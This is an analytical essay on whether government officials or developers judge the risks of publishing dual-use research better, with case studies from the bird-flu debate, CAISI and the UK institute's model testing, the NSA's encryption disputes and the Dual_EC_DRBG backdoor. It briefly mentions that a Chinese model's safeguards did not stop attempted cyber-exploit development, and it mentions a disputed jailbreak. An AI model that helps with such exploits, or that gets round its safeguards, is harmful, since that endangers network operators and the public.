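Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, denied that it had reversed its position. He said it had received confidential information about both the benefits and the risks, according to KFF Health News' *Discussion Of NSABB Recommendation To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Studies To Continue*. The compromise that the board had proposed in 2011 was also no longer realistic. Patterson wrote that officials were still trying to develop a secure way to share sensitive findings with selected people, but according to CIDRAP News, discussions after the board's first recommendation had led to the conclusion that nobody could do so quickly, if at all.

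Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against Fouchier's paper, later compared the affair to the parable in which blind men each touch one part of an elephant and disagree about what the animal is like. She added that there was still no agreement on how to oversee such research (Ehrlich, 2014, *H5N1*). The comparison fits the benefits and the security briefing, where members lacked some of the evidence. It fits the virus itself less well, because all 18 members had read the same paper and still disagreed about what Fouchier had made.

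### What CAISI can do

Scientists and engineers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine unreleased models for what its website calls "demonstrable risks" (Reuters, *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*). Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend. A developer can therefore discuss a technical result with someone there who understands it.

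But few such people work there. CAISI's budget was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody yet knew the exact cost.

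CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him and resigned on 20 July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

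These changes matter less for testing than for what happens afterwards. Scientists can examine a model while there is no permanent director, but someone senior has to explain the findings to a cabinet secretary and defend them against people who want a different answer.

The halt to published reports makes CAISI's expertise harder to judge. In May the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and Republican senator Ted Budd cited the evaluation in a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026). According to Hindustan Times, the June halt was to last while officials implemented Executive Order 14409, and internal testing continued. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) shows that members of Congress were objecting by 30 June, earlier than the Associated Press account suggests.

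The halt may not have been complete. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted findings from a July evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart. Those findings may have come out because the British took part. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), Khanna complained only that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

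When testers publish their methods, other scientists can repeat the tests and find mistakes. Without publication, a developer that receives an unfavorable finding from CAISI has to rely on the reputation of the center's staff.

### The British institute and the NSA

The UK's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISI, and Transformer says it has more than three times the staff. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI. This is good evidence that the institute is skilled, but weaker evidence that CAISI is not, because CAISI may have found problems that the companies did not credit to it or could not disclose.

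The institute and CAISI, for example, tested whether Kimi K3's safeguards would stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. According to the passage Khanna quotes, the safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". The test measured the safeguards, and an attempt can fail, so a power company cannot tell from the result how likely the model is to break into its systems.

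The institute can also draw on intelligence work. It cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and GCHQ's former chief AI officer became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Its staff are therefore better placed than most scientists to learn who might misuse a model, and than most intelligence officers to judge what the model can do.

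The NSA has much greater resources than either testing body. It keeps the size of its workforce secret, but it has long been reputed to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023. Its staff find and exploit software flaws for intelligence work, so they can judge from experience whether an attack devised by a model would succeed against a real network.

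Outsiders can do little to check officials' conclusions about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. No expert outside this process can catch an error. The Federation proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency.

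Even skilled testers lack good methods for some systems. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests of a flight-booking agent, for instance, checked only whether it made the right booking. A tester would have to examine every step to notice a serious mistake along the way.

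### Why skill in cyber security does not carry over

Cyber security is unusually convenient to test. A tester can copy a network, let a model attack it and see within hours whether the model got in. If the test goes wrong, the tester can delete the copy and start again, provided it was isolated. Defenders can often repair a flaw in days or weeks.

In biology, a tester may need months in a secure laboratory to find out whether a model's instructions work, and some experiments are too dangerous to try. Written instructions leave out practical skills learned at the bench, so a model can pass an exam on viruses without enabling a beginner to make a virus. Defence against a pathogen may mean developing a vaccine and persuading millions of people to take it. A specialist in network attacks has no special knowledge of any of this. In the United States, much of the relevant expertise is in the health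 and agriculture departments, which have no named role in the review under Executive Order 14409.

A new way of training AI models is hard to assess for a different reason, because it has no particular target. Its danger depends on what other developers will build with it, perhaps years later. A method that helps small models may also do nothing for large ones, and finding out requires training large models, which only a few companies can afford to do often. CAISI has to pay for staff and computing from the same $10 million. The NSA could learn whether one finished model is good at hacking and still not know how much a training method would improve the next one.

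Officials may therefore have to rely on the developer or its competitors to understand a research method. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) warn that AI companies are often best placed to produce the expertise regulators need. They also found that inviting public comments can partly remedy this. In 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. For the voluntary review, however, officials showed a draft to large AI companies and kept the final text from everyone else.

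### Questions an official can settle

An official can settle a question of fact when the official's agency has evidence that others lack. The NSA, for example, may have such evidence about foreign attacks, and CISA may have it about which federal agencies have installed a patch. A developer has no better source for these facts, but an official from another department may only be repeating what someone else said.

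Officials can help answer questions about private targets but rarely settle them. For example, CISA might know that hundreds of power companies use a vulnerable program but not which of them have disconnected it from the internet.

People outside government can test whether a result works and whether it gives attackers anything new. Official testers may sometimes have the best answer, but another team can check it and prove them wrong. The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak was partly about questions like these.

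No expert can settle how much danger the public should accept in return for a benefit. Two people could agree on every number in the power station example and still disagree about publishing, because one would rather have accidental shutdowns every year than a small chance of a national blackout. An official can say which risk the government prefers. But if the official says only that publication would harm national security, the developer cannot tell whether the official is relying on a fact about attackers, a technical judgment about the method or a preference for caution.

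## What officials are rewarded and blamed for

A well-informed, well-meaning official can still advise against publication too often. If the official clears a paper and somebody uses it to shut down a power station, reporters will ask who approved it. If the official blocks the paper and power companies keep having faults that it would have helped them find, nobody will connect the two, and the engineers who needed the paper may never learn that it existed.

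Officials can have this bias while acting in good faith. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, cites interviews in which managers in Britain's National Health Service described both a sense of vocation and a wish to protect their reputations. One manager with nearly 20 years' service had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

Elected politicians have similar reasons for caution. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that they try harder to avoid blame than to win credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Weaver lists scapegoating and "passing the buck" among the results. The White House's denial that it had approved the GPT-5.6 launch looks like an example.

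### Evidence from drug approval

The best evidence on this bias comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes a former commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but committees had held hearings to criticise approvals. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, also argues, plausibly, that companies seldom complain in public because they will need the agency's approval again.

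Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about refusing a useful one. They would give equal weight to a death caused by a drug and a death caused by the lack of one. Suppose a drug saves 15 patients in 100 and kills 10. A regulator who gave deaths caused by the drug one and a half times as much weight as deaths caused by the lack of it would see no difference between approving and refusing it, although approval would save a net five lives per 100 patients.

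Zeckhauser had met this attitude when his wife had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors said they disliked bone marrow transplants because the procedure killed 4 per cent of patients. When the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that it would also raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered.

American patients used to wait longer than Europeans for many drugs. The gap narrowed after a 1992 law set target times for reviews, and the median review of a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. That law also let the FDA charge companies fees, so extra resources may explain much of the improvement. The FDA's response to AIDS activists is a clearer test of the role of blame. The activists made the people harmed by delay visible, and two weeks after they protested against the FDA in October 1988, the agency announced a faster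 process for HIV drugs.

Regulators can be too lax as well as too cautious. The usual statistical standard for drug trials accepts a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, using data on how much damage each disease does. They calculated that regulators should accept a 27.9 per cent chance for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it in an advanced form, but only 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual standard is too strict for one disease and too lax for the other, which is a reason to doubt any single rule for all AI research.

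A reviewer can also exaggerate a risk through a series of cautious assumptions. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the Environmental Protection Agency has sometimes multiplied high estimates for each part of a calculation, which produced a final figure beyond the 99th percentile of the likely range. In the power station example, the best estimate of added damage was $200 million a year. A reviewer who doubled the number of attacks, the added chance of success and the cost of each success would get $1.6 billion, which is eight times too high, even though each assumption might sound prudent. Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that nobody has documented this habit well at the FDA.

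### The blame calculation

A simple calculation shows how far blame could shift an official's decision to approve or block publication. Let *p* be the chance that publishing a result causes harm. The official loses *B* if approved work does harm, and *c* if blocked work would have been harmless. These losses include criticism, damage to the official's career and regret.

Approving the work gives the official an expected loss of *pB*. Blocking it gives an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*c*. An official who cares only about these losses will block the work when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

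*p* > *c* / (*B* + *c*)

With *B* = 100 and *c* = 1, the official's threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Suppose society would lose 100 if harmful work were published and 10 if harmless work were blocked. Society's threshold is then 10/110, or about 9 per cent. The official will block work with a risk between 1 and 9 per cent, although society would be better off if it were published.

| Chance of harm | Official's expected loss if approved / blocked | Society's expected loss if published / blocked | Result |
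|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 10.0 | Official rightly approves |
| 5% | 5.0 / 1.0 | 5.0 / 9.5 | Official wrongly blocks |
| 20% | 20.0 / 0.8 | 20.0 / 8.0 | Official rightly blocks |

The numbers are invented, and only the ratio between the two losses matters. The gap would close if officials suffered ten times as much for blocking harmless work, which is roughly what the AIDS activists were trying to achieve.

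Most officials also care about the public. An official who weighed society's losses equally with personal ones would face a combined loss of 200 from publishing harmful work and 11 from blocking harmless work, and would therefore block work with more than about a 5 per cent chance of harm. Concern for the public therefore reduces the gap between the official's threshold and society's, but doesn't eliminate it.

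The calculation assumes a choice between publishing and blocking. An official who could ask for a two-week delay or a paper without its code might avoid most of the blame while depriving readers of much less. The calculation also assumes that blocking a result prevents the harm. If a rival laboratory is about to publish the same method, blocking does little for society but still protects the official, who can say that the dangerous paper came from somewhere else.

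An official who only gives advice has even less to lose by objecting. If the developer publishes anyway and harm follows, the official can point to the warning. If no harm follows, few people will remember the objection. The main risk is that developers will stop listening to an official who objects to everything.

The bias can reverse for a very large catastrophe, because an official can lose no more than a career, however many people die. If society would lose 10,000 from the harm and 10 from blocking harmless work, it should block work when the chance of harm is above about 0.1 per cent. The official's threshold remains at 1 per cent, so the official would approve some work that ought to stay unpublished.

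Officials may also undervalue the chance to learn. Viscusi and Zeckhauser compare two treatments for a patient who is treated in each of two periods. One is known to work half the time. The other is new, and its success rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with an average of 50. Starting with the new treatment is better, because the patient can stay on it if it works and switch if it doesn't. On their assumptions, the patient can then expect about 1.08 healthy periods instead of 1. The same reasoning favours a cautious trial of an unfamiliar AI service, which the developer can switch off, but not the publication of weights, which the developer can't switch off.

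### Secrecy as a habit

Security agencies punish disclosure far more reliably than needless secrecy. An employee who leaks a classified document can lose their job or go to prison. Under the executive order on classification, officials should not classify information if they have significant doubt that it needs to be secret, and they can be penalized for breaking the order's rules. But agencies rarely punish anyone for marking a harmless document secret.

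In 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation. The public can read an ordinary regulation and object to it, but often cannot tell what a secrecy decision covers. The commission reported that officials were creating about 400,000 new secrets a year at the Top Secret level alone.

Nobody knows how many classification decisions are unnecessary. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that the share might be as high as half. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read did not need to be classified. Both estimates were impressions and did not come from a random sample.

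Newer figures are no more precise. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the system, reported about 95 million classification decisions in 2012 and around 50 million in 2017. Most of these repeated or summarised existing secrets. The office later stopped publishing these totals because it considered agencies' counts unreliable. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security, partly by making information harder to share. Her statement is stronger evidence than a critic's complaint because she was responsible for many of the agencies involved.

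An official trained in this system may treat silence as the safe choice when a developer brings in an unpublished result. This habit can also make the official's advice worse, because outside scientists cannot judge whether the problem is real unless someone describes it to them.

### Agencies that use weaknesses and repair them

The NSA's two jobs, spying on foreign systems and protecting American ones, can conflict. If the agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can exploit the flaw for intelligence or tell the maker to repair it. An NSA official who asks a laboratory to keep a flaw secret may therefore want to allow time for a repair or to keep the flaw exploitable.

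The US government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a previously unknown flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat tells other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they agree with the proposal to disclose or withhold the flaw. If they disagree, the agencies discuss it and take the dispute to a board that includes the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments as well as the intelligence agencies. The board votes if it cannot reach agreement, and it reconsiders withheld flaws every year.

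Officials release little information about the outcomes. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that they had first considered in earlier years, but did not report how many they kept secret.

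Keeping a software flaw secret can harm other people. The NSA reportedly exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. After somebody stole the agency's attack code, Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the code in April, and in May other attackers used it in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals.

The NSA can also gain credit for helping to get flaws fixed. In January 2020 it reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and allowed the company to name the agency as the source. That gave NSA staff public recognition for protecting people, which they would not have received for secretly using the flaw.

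Dual_EC_DRBG is a more troubling case, because it concerned advice to scientists and companies. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot predict, and Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating them. NIST, the US standards institute, adopted it in 2006 with the NSA's support. The standard included two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, but did not show how they were chosen.

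In a simplified version of the method, the generator holds a secret number *r* in each round and uses *rQ* to produce its output and *rP* to prepare the next round. If whoever chose the points *P* and *Q* knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they can recover *rQ* from the output, with at most about 65,000 guesses to fill in some missing digits. Multiplying *rQ* by *d* gives them *rP*, and therefore every later number. Anyone else would find it practically impossible to work out *d*.

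Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in 2007 but did not claim that the NSA knew *d*. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had written the standard and put a weakness in it. That month NIST advised people to stop using the method, and in 2014 it withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

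The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it held the secret number, but its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method once researchers had raised the problem. That year the network equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had altered its software. Outside researchers worked out that the intruders had replaced *Q* with a point of their own, taking advantage of the same design that could have served the NSA.

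NIST had accepted advice from the NSA, which knew more about cryptography than NIST's own staff and had an interest in the answer. In 2014, a panel of outside experts told NIST to employ more cryptographers and rely less on the NSA. AI developers are in a similar position when the NSA assesses a finding they cannot fully assess themselves, and the agency's greater expertise does not protect them from a conflict of interest.

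### Pressure to let a model out

Fear of criticism can also make officials too lenient. In Leaver's account, a regulated company knows whether a decision was right, while the public usually doesn't. The company complains when an official is wrongly strict but stays quiet when an official is wrongly generous. Able officials can still risk being strict because they are usually right. Less able ones are tempted to be generous because the company will never expose such mistakes.

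Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices. When a company's costs fall, a commission ought to review its prices, but the company would rather avoid a review. Commissioners with longer terms, who had less reason to worry about their next job, were more likely to order reviews when costs fell. Each extra year in a term was associated with savings of about $20 a year for a typical household. This evidence is about electricity bills, but an official who is unsure about an AI model may feel the same temptation if its developer has direct access to the president.

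Officials may treat large and small developers differently. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, model a regulator that knows less about a product than the company does. They expect wrongful approvals to favour large companies and wrongful refusals to fall on small ones when testing is short, and the opposite when testing is long. If a 30-day review counts as short, small AI laboratories have more reason than large ones to fear a mistaken objection.

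The clearest recent example of pressure towards release is President Trump's decision on 21 May 2026 not to sign an executive order on AI. He told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that David Sacks, who had left the White House in March, telephoned Trump that day to object, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks feared that the order's voluntary review would work as a licensing system and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Earlier that week he had reportedly said he would not oppose the order.

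Some details are disputed. Musk publicly denied pressing the administration to shelve the order, according to PYMNTS. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Scheduling may have contributed to the postponement, but the reason Trump gave on the record concerned the order's contents.

Industry was divided over the review. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it, while Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that compete with them. Each side had both commercial reasons and policy arguments for its position.

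The lobbying also achieved less than it first appeared to. Trump signed a revised order 12 days later, without a public ceremony. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls this a victory for the pro-industry faction and says that the May draft would have made reviews mandatory. But Kahn and Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* both describe that draft as voluntary, as does the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, found the signed order "substantially the same" apart from the shorter review. Some in the industry had wanted the review cut to 14 days, but the signed order set it at 30.

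Officials can also be blamed for restricting AI. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the FDA's. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". In the blame calculation, an official who expected to lose 50 instead of 1 for blocking harmless work would approve anything with less than a 33 per cent chance of harm.

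The political rewards may be changing. Kahn cites a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so results from other pollsters would be more persuasive. After the November elections, the White House cancelled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). An official might therefore give different advice on the same model in May and December, even if the technical evidence had not changed.

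### Who the testing centre answers to

The U.S. Department of Commerce describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. The centre's page at NIST adds the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Transformer points out that the department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety testing. A scientist at CAISI who finds a serious fault in an American model therefore works for an organisation that is also supposed to help that model succeed.

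In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Critics of the staff's informal reporting to the White House told the Associated Press they feared that officials there might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models, so its staff had reason to want more influence. But informal reporting leaves few records, so outsiders would struggle to find out who had asked for a change. No published evidence shows that anyone has altered a test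 result.

Besides the Kimi K3 evaluation, the centre released an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, after the June instruction to stop publishing. In asking the White House to let the centre publish, Budd praised its earlier work for showing that Chinese models were less secure. Officials can earn political credit for exposing a foreign rival's faults, but exposing an American company's faults may bring a complaint. There is also an innocent explanation for the focus on Chinese models, since the centre tests unreleased American models in confidence but can download Chinese ones like anyone else.

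The new task force above these officials has a similar incentive. The president instructed it to ensure America "continues to lead the World", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its members could reasonably regard a long delay to an American model as a failure.

### What developers gain and lose

Developers have stronger financial reasons than officials to get the answer they want. If they wait, laboratories may lose customers to rivals and researchers may lose credit for discoveries. A company preparing to sell shares wants impressive results before the sale, though it also risks lawsuits if it hides a serious danger from investors. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that the September accord between Trump and six companies did not change these commercial incentives. According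 to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg reportedly proposed and then wrote the accord, so a company it was meant to restrain helped choose its terms.

Companies can profit from warning of danger too. When Anthropic said that Mythos could greatly strengthen cyberattacks, it was also advertising what the model could do. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of uncontrolled hacking were overstated. Anthropic's statement alone is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was, though the warning may have been sincere, and the company gave up sales by limiting access.

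The blame calculation also applies to developers. Suppose a harmful release does 100 units of damage to society, but the developer bears only 20 of them through lawsuits and lost trust, and it loses 10 units by holding back harmless work. The developer will then release anything with less than a 33 per cent chance of harm (10/30), although society's threshold is still 9 per cent.

On these numbers, officials wrongly refuse work with a risk between 1 and 9 per cent, and developers wrongly release work with a risk between 9 and 33 per cent. An official's refusal at 5 per cent risk leaves society 4.5 worse off, while a developer's release at 20 per cent leaves it 12 worse off. Officials would do more damage overall only if cases like the first outnumbered cases like the second by more than about 2.7 to 1.

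The claim that officials are the more biased party is plausible for ordinary research papers, because few of them are dangerous. It is much less convincing for the most capable models. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the share of the harm it bears shrinks as the possible disaster grows. The claim also fails when officials expect more criticism for delay than for harm, as some probably did in May 2026.

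The two biases do not always conflict. A developer may want to keep a valuable method from rivals, and an official may want to avoid blame if the method is misused. Both would then favour withholding it, but their agreement would be weak evidence that it is dangerous. Nobody involved in the decision would represent the scientists and companies that might have used the method.

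## Encryption research and the NSA, in the 1970s and in 2026

Encryption research outside government has alarmed the NSA twice. In the 1970s academics invented stronger ways to encrypt messages, and the agency feared that foreign governments would use them to block its surveillance. In 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in encryption that people already rely on, and the agency reportedly asked them to pause the work.

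### What public-key encryption depends on

People who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key in advance, for instance by sending it with a courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key, which unscrambles it. In the RSA system, the public key includes the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who recovered the primes could work out the private key, as TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* explains. Splitting a small product such as 3,233 into 61 times 53 is easy, but the widely used RSA-2048 has a product of 617 digits, and no published method would let an ordinary computer split it in a useful time. Another common system, elliptic-curve cryptography, depends on a different problem. Nobody has proved that either problem is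 hard, so confidence in both systems comes from decades of failed attempts to solve them.

A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. NIST therefore released three post-quantum standards in August 2024 to replace the older systems, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Two of them use puzzles about lattices, which Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* describes as repeating grids of points, here with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The third uses scrambling functions that are easy to run but very hard to reverse.

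### A letter and two secrecy orders

Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key encryption in 1976. The NSA accepted that they had used no classified material. It still regarded their technique as classified, according to its internal history, quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Hellman had tried to avoid a clash by asking the agency which subjects to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him.

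In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers, to warn that the institute and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The researchers could not have known this when they read the letter, and had to take the threat seriously.

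Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised that publication was probably legal, although a court might have to decide whether a talk on encryption counted as an arms export. By Hellman's account, Schwartz also said the university would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to speak at an IEEE symposium that October. Hellman gave their talks because Stanford could more easily justify paying a professor's legal bills. The students stood on stage while he spoke, and the government took no action.

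The secrecy orders had more legal force. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason, time limit or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. The inventors protested and newspapers took up their cases. Officials withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and lifted the restriction on the scrambler in October.

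Other results had already spread too far for an order to work. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT, who invented RSA, offered a report on it to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for a copy.

### What Inman learned, and what the NSA missed

Inman went to California to find out why academics cared so much about encryption. Governments were then its main buyers, and he recalled that the only other early customers were drug dealers. Researchers at Stanford told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government was not going to provide that protection. The NSA knew far more than the researchers about breaking codes, but it had not noticed this need.

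Inman still wanted more control, and he first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's history describes the proposal as "dead on arrival" for political reasons. In a public speech, he said he worried that the government had too little power over private cryptography, while others worried that it had too much. By 1980, the Justice Department had concluded that applying the existing export rules to publications was unconstitutional, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

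Research grants gave the NSA another form of influence. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university science, agreed in 1977 to let the NSA review proposals on cryptography, but said it would not accept unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman wrote that open publication of Adleman and Rivest's likely results would seriously harm national security. He suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would be classified.

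The foundation funded Adleman in December 1980, on condition that he report any result that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different clause before Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

These reviews had already failed once by the NSA's own standards. Its reviewers, though expert codebreakers, had approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because they could not tell from his proposal that the mathematics would matter. According to the agency's history, he had described the project so generally that they "did not spot the threat".

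Later evidence has also cast doubt on Inman's assurances about DES, the government's own encryption standard, which banks used widely. The NSA had urged IBM, which designed DES, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the final version had 1/256 as many as a 64-bit version. In 1979 Inman said it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it. Stanford Magazine, drawing on declassified documents, judges his statements to have been misleading if not incorrect. In 1998 the digital-rights group EFF found a DES key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

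### The voluntary review of 1981

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the agency. The group had not sought security clearances for its members, and it rejected the idea partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

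The Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result. Denning (1981) published these terms in a computing journal, in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, so anyone could read them, unlike the terms of the White House's 2026 framework.

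Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that the government needed controls. The review of papers never became compulsory, so his main prediction was wrong. But he was better placed than his colleagues to see the danger, because he had been subject to a secrecy order himself.

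By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a national security problem in two. Wallerstein reports that the agency and the authors resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. In 1989 the NSA said it approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received. The scheme let nearly all the research through and gave the agency an early look at work that would have appeared anyway. Both sides also avoided a court case that either might have lost.

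We know less about whether the NSA's review of papers prevented any harm. The agency worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, could slip through and damage national security. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as journals did, because copies would already be circulating by the time it objected.

### The Merkle paper

In 1989, Xerox executives told the *New York Times* that the NSA had said it would prefer that a paper by Ralph Merkle not appear (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). Merkle, by then at Xerox's research centre in California, had written about fast encryption that ran as ordinary software, when most encryption needed expensive equipment. Xerox had shown the paper to officials while seeking an export licence for a program. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper.

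Merkle had already given the paper to colleagues for comment, and one of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant. On 13 July Gilmore posted it to a computer network that reached more than 8,000 sites. He offered printed copies for $10 and cited the export rules' exemption for published information (Gilmore 1989, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*). He faced no charges, and Xerox did not sue.

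The participants disagreed about why Xerox had held the paper back. Gilmore wrote that a division of the company sold a lot to the NSA, which had threatened to take its business elsewhere. Xerox's head of research, William Spencer, said it was a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. Gilmore was repeating what others had told him, and Xerox had reason to protect a customer, so neither account is strong evidence. Merkle wrote to the sites that he disagreed with Gilmore's action.

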